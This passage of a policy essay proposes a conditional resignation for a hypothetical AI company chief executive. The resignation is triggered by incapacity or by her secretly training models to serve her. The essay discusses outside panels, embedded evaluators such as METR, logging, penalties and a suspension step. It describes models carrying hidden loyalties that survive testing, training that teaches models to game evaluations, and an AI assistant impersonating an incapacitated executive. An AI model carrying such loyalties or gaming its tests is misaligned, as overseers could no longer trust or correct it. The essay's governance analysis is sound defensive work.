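The report mainly recommends rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, wider sharing of the strongest systems and more government oversight. These recommendations don't include a conditional resignation, which would deal with the later problem of how to remove the chief executive once an audit has found something.

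### A resignation for Ruth Calder

Imagine that Ruth Calder founded an AI company incorporated in Delaware. She is its chief executive, sits on its board and holds 40% of the shareholder votes. In January 2027, while she is healthy and her staff trust her, she signs a document with these terms:

1. There are two triggers. One is a finding that she is too ill to make the decisions her job requires. The other is a finding that she has secretly directed the company's AI systems to gain or keep personal power.
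2. An outside panel of five declares whether a trigger has occurred, by at least three votes. For illness it relies on two neurologists. The independent directors choose two members, an association of AI evaluators chooses two, and those four choose the fifth.
3. When the panel makes a declaration, Calder resigns from every post at the company.
4. She keeps 5% of the votes. The company counts the rest of her votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes.
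5. A successor whom she has named, and the board has approved, takes over immediately.

The fourth term prevents a small error in Calder's share of the vote. If the company cancelled 35 of her 40 votes in every 100, she would have 5 of the remaining 65, or 7.7% rather than 5%. Anthropic already has a similar rule for its Class F share, which follows other shareholders' votes when the company's founders deadlock.

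The document would be weak by itself. Under Delaware law, Calder could probably withdraw her resignation as a director before the panel ruled, and the board would still have to dismiss her as chief executive. The company therefore puts the main terms in its charter, gives the panel the power to dismiss her, and requires the panel's consent to any change. The arrangement is still weakest on her board seat, because if she withdrew that resignation in time, the other shareholders would have to vote her out. The limit on her own votes would make this much easier.

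### If she has a stroke

If Calder had a severe stroke on a Sunday night, her husband and the hospital would know at once, and her chief of staff would know by morning. None of them would have to tell the panel, and her doctors might not be free to. Mitterrand's doctor could not correct the false bulletins about the president's health without breaking the law on medical secrecy. Calder should therefore sign a waiver in advance that lets any doctor treating her speak to the panel.

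Calder could not evade her commitment while unconscious, but her aides could hide her condition. They might say she was resting, and an AI assistant with access to her accounts could go on answering messages in her style for days. It would help to let the panel order an examination whenever it had been unable to see her in person for 72 hours, a rule similar to the Colorado clinic's on missing samples.

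By Wednesday the neurologists have reported and the successor is in charge. But Calder has lost her job permanently, even though she may recover by the summer. Her family, doctors and staff would all foresee this, so they would hesitate to call the panel. The medical trigger should instead make the successor acting chief executive for up to 180 days. Calder would resign only if she had not recovered by then, and the neurologists would decide whether she had. She should not be able to end the transfer herself by declaring that she has recovered, as an American president can under Section 3.

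A milder stroke is harder to handle, because she might still be able to talk, insist that she is fine and refuse to see the neurologists. The panel could treat the refusal as grounds for a temporary handover, which would do her little harm if she is right, since an examination would end it. She could also conceal a slow illness such as early dementia for a year or more, so the document should require a yearly examination by a doctor the panel chooses.

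With these changes, the medical half of the instrument would probably work. Few people would gain from keeping an incapacitated chief executive in office for long, and doctors she does not employ could examine her for evidence of incapacity.

### If she turns the systems to her own use

Now suppose Calder is healthy. In March 2028 she has two engineers secretly train the company's next model to favor her. Government agencies will soon use the model, and she wants it to pass her information about officials' plans. The engineers disguise the training data as a security project.

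| Step | Who would know | Who could act | How Calder could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives the order | Calder and two engineers | Either engineer, by reporting her | Choose loyal engineers, or give the work to AI agents |
| Somebody notices an odd training run | Security staff or outside evaluators | The same people, by asking for the records | Call the project confidential, or delete the records |
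| The panel investigates | The panel and its witnesses | Any three members | Delay, dismiss witnesses, put pressure on members |
| The panel declares the trigger | Everybody | The successor, the directors and the staff | Sue, rally the staff, or keep a hidden way into the systems |

Calder is most likely to escape at the first step. A conspiracy normally needs people, who might talk, but AI companies now need fewer people for such work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If Calder could give the whole task to AI agents, there might be no human witness.

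Calder could also use the trigger's wording to defend herself. Chief executives use every tool they have to make their companies more powerful, and they gain from it personally. Suppose she had only asked an unreleased model how to win over two wavering directors. Panel members would disagree about whether this was the misconduct she had described in 2027 or preparation for a meeting.

A trigger based on records would be easier to apply. The company could record every use its executives make of its strongest systems in a log that the independent directors can read, and the panel could treat any unlogged use as a breach. The panel would then have to establish only that Calder had avoided the log, whatever her motives. She could still write misleading entries, but investigators often find it easier to prove that a record is false than to prove intent.

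Even so, the company's head would stay in office throughout the inquiry and control the records, the budget and the witnesses' jobs. The panel would need someone inside the company whom she could not dismiss.

### Embedded evaluators

Since September 2026, the leading AI companies have been giving outsiders access to their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training methods were sound. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said the next day that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's version included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish.

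By October, six employees of METR, the nonprofit model evaluator, had equipment and workspace at Anthropic and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A worried engineer could talk to them in person, which is much better than having to write to a panel of strangers.

METR published its first reports under this arrangement on November 5, 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access. They are good evidence that such a team can publicly disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

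Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not check most of its reasoning, however. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and Calder would give the same one for withholding the records of her security project. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. In Calder's case, a similar notice would tell the public that something was missing, but not what it was.

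In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, arguing that the nonprofit has too few staff, that its employees are too close to Anthropic's, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. METR had acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts employees of the labs. The standard of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mainly concerns money. For example, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

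Friendship would matter a lot if evaluators had to decide whether to end someone's career. METR's November disagreement suggests that its staff can contradict people they know, but disputing a colleague's risk estimate is much easier than accusing him of plotting. Gyges's point about revocation is harder to answer. If the evaluators asked too many questions about the training run, Calder could revoke their access and blame a security breach.

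The evaluators might also look in the right place and still miss a secret loyalty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the tests. A secret loyalty is designed to survive testing, so the evaluators would probably have to rely on records and witnesses.

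### What the proposed laws would add

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But METR can only write about a company's officers and directors, while American bank regulators can order a bank to remove them.

A government could supply the missing authority, but no current plan does. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

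In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under his plan the government could block a risky training run. If a law also required companies to admit evaluators, Calder could no longer send them home, which would remove the worst weakness that Gyges identified. The law could also limit her influence over which evaluators came. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that a company cannot shop for a lenient one.

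But all five parts concern models and the speed of development. An official could stop Calder's next training run but would have no say over whether she kept her job. The plan's prospects are also poor for now. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

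OpenAI's internal arrangements leave the same gap. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or his designee makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, though the safety and security committee can halt a release. The AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board, but he has no vote there.

At both companies, then, the people best placed to discover misconduct by the chief executive have no power to dismiss him, and the evidence may never reach the directors who do. The companies could narrow this gap by contract, without a new law. The contract could let evaluators take unredacted findings about a chief executive straight to the independent directors, or at Anthropic to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and could forbid the company to end the evaluators' access without the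 consent of those directors or trustees. Anthropic's reason for redacting would not apply, because directors already have to keep the company's secrets.

### When staying becomes more valuable

Suppose Calder's document also makes her pay a penalty if she fights the panel and loses. In the model from the first section, V is the value of staying, L is the penalty, q is the chance of detection, and p is the chance of enforcement. Because she would lose the office as well as pay the penalty, she leaves voluntarily only if q × p is greater than V ÷ (V + L).

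An ordinary chief executive's V might rise slowly, but Calder's could double every year because whoever directs her systems can do more as they improve. Those systems could also help her hide what she does. The table assumes a fixed penalty of 50, a p of 0.8, and a q that starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.1 each year.

| Year | V | Chance of enforcement needed (V ÷ (V + 50)) | Actual chance (q × p) | What Calder does |
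|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.64 | Leaves |
| 2028 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Leaves |
| 2029 | 80 | 0.62 | 0.48 | Stays |
| 2030 | 160 | 0.76 | 0.40 | Stays |
| 2031 | 320 | 0.86 | 0.32 | Stays |

If q stayed at 0.8, she would still leave in 2029 but would resist from 2030 on. Better monitoring therefore delays her resistance by one year. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the value of the office keeps growing and the penalty does not.

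Calder could make the penalty grow by pledging shares instead of a fixed sum. If the shares were worth 50 in 2027 and doubled in value every year along with V, the required chance of enforcement would stay at 0.29. The actual chance in 2031, 0.32, would still be just enough. A founder's wealth is mostly in shares, so this term is practical, and it is probably the best single improvement to the document.

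The threat of losing shares would still fail against the plot that Davidson and his colleagues feared, because somebody who expects to control a government will not worry about shares. Success would also reduce p, the probability of being penalized, to nearly zero, because no court or panel would be left to enforce the penalty. Penalties can deter a chief executive who wants to keep a very good job, but somebody has to stop a would-be dictator early, while they still have only the powers of a chief executive.

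### Power after resignation

Suppose the panel rules against Calder and she leaves. Her successor is a friend she chose, and hundreds of employees hold shares whose value may depend on her return, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. She could be running the company again within a week, with or without a title.

The document can deal with some of this. The independent directors should be able to pass over the named successor if the panel's findings involve that person, and they should keep a second candidate ready. Calder could agree to forfeit more shares if she recruits the company's staff or gives its managers instructions within a year.

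Ending her access to the company's systems is more urgent, and the document she signed does not cover it. Security staff would have to close her accounts within the hour, replace any passwords and keys she might know, and look for copies of the models outside the company. They should rehearse this while she is in office and on good terms with them, because otherwise they will first attempt it when many employees are angry.

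None of that would remove a secret loyalty. If the engineers finished their work, the model would keep serving Calder after she had lost all her positions and access, and it might help pass the same loyalty to the company's next models. Calder's successor would have to withdraw the model and have its training checked by people who did not use the company's own AI. If they could not establish what the model had learned, the company would have to go back to a version from before March 2028, at great expense.

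### What a signature would tell people

A chief executive who never intends to misuse AI seems to lose nothing by signing. Competition is no excuse for refusing, either. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a petition for a slower pace in which, according to Axios, they acknowledge that no lab can risk slowing down alone. But Calder could sign even if none of her rivals did, because her company would go on training models under her successor and would not have to slow down.

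But an honest leader does risk that the panel will remove her by mistake or out of malice. And a dishonest leader who is confident of hiding the evidence can sign just as easily. People can therefore learn more from a signature when the document would be harder to evade.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 chief executives are honest, meaning they would never misuse their systems, and the other 10 would. Seventy-two of the honest ones sign, and 18 refuse because they distrust the panel. If the document is easy to evade, perhaps 6 of the 10 dishonest ones also sign. Then 72 of the 78 signers are honest, or 92%, which is barely more than the 90% among all chief executives. Of the 22 who refuse, 18 are honest, or 82%.

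If the document is hard to evade, perhaps only 2 of the dishonest leaders sign. The share of honest people is then 97% among signers and 69% among those who refuse. A refusal is more informative than a signature in both cases, but most of those who refuse are still honest. A board should respond to a refusal by asking questions, most usefully what the leader would sign instead. A refusal is much more informative if the leader rejects every possible panel than if they object to particular members and can suggest others.

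Even this signal would stop working if investors made signing the document a condition of funding, because everyone would sign. Schelling's worry about "voluntary" vows would apply too. But the terms would still apply to those who had signed, which may matter more than what others could learn from the signature.

The best argument for having Calder sign is that it would help her employees judge whether she should go. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without giving examples, the staff had to decide within days whom to believe. Calder's employees would have a definition of misconduct that she had written herself, a ruling by people who did not want her job, and her own earlier statement that such a ruling meant she should step aside. An engineer considering signing a letter in her support would at least have to explain why the statement she made in 2027 was wrong.

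This would help only if the staff had heard of the document before the crisis and the panel could publish enough evidence to persuade them. It would not change the value of the staff's shares. A written standard can also protect a bad leader whose misconduct is not quite serious enough to meet it. Calder could lie to her directors about a product and then point out that the panel had made no finding. Her document should therefore state that the board can still dismiss her for any other reason.

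### How rivals or a government could misuse the trigger

An enemy could use Calder's commitment against her without proving that she had done anything wrong. A rival could pay an employee to plant false records of a secret training run, or file a complaint before an important product launch. A government might want a more compliant chief executive. If a panel like Calder's could have removed Amodei during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in February 2026, officials could also have pressured its five members.

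Requiring more votes for removal would protect guilty leaders as well as innocent ones. Suppose an honest panel member votes to remove a guilty chief executive 80% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. If the members judge independently, the chances of removal are as follows.

| | Three of five votes needed | Four of five votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, honest panel | 94% | 74% |
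| Innocent, honest panel | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Innocent, two members working for an enemy | 27% | 3% |
| Guilty, two members loyal to the chief executive | 51% | 0% |

A four-vote rule is much safer against an outside enemy, but it lets a chief executive who controls two members stay indefinitely. The greater danger comes from whoever can influence the panel more easily. Calder sees the company's directors every month and employs people the evaluators know, but a government can threaten any of the panel's members.

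The calculation also overstates the panel's reliability, because all five members would see the same evidence. A good forgery might deceive all of them, and they might have nothing to judge if someone deleted the evidence thoroughly.

One way to handle both dangers is to split the decision into two steps. Three votes could suspend Calder for 60 days on full pay, and four could remove her permanently. If she were innocent and had two enemies on the panel, she would face a 27% chance of suspension and a 3% chance of removal. If she were guilty and had two friends on the panel, it could never remove her but would still have a 50% chance of suspending her.

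For those 60 days she would not control the records. The successor could open the files she had called confidential, and the two engineers could talk without fearing for their jobs. Investigators could compare the suspicious records with the company's backups, which might expose either a forgery or a plot. If the investigators found a plot and her friends still voted to keep her, the directors could dismiss her under their ordinary powers, with better evidence than OpenAI's board gave its staff in 2023. A rival that only wanted her out of the way during a product launch would still have succeeded.
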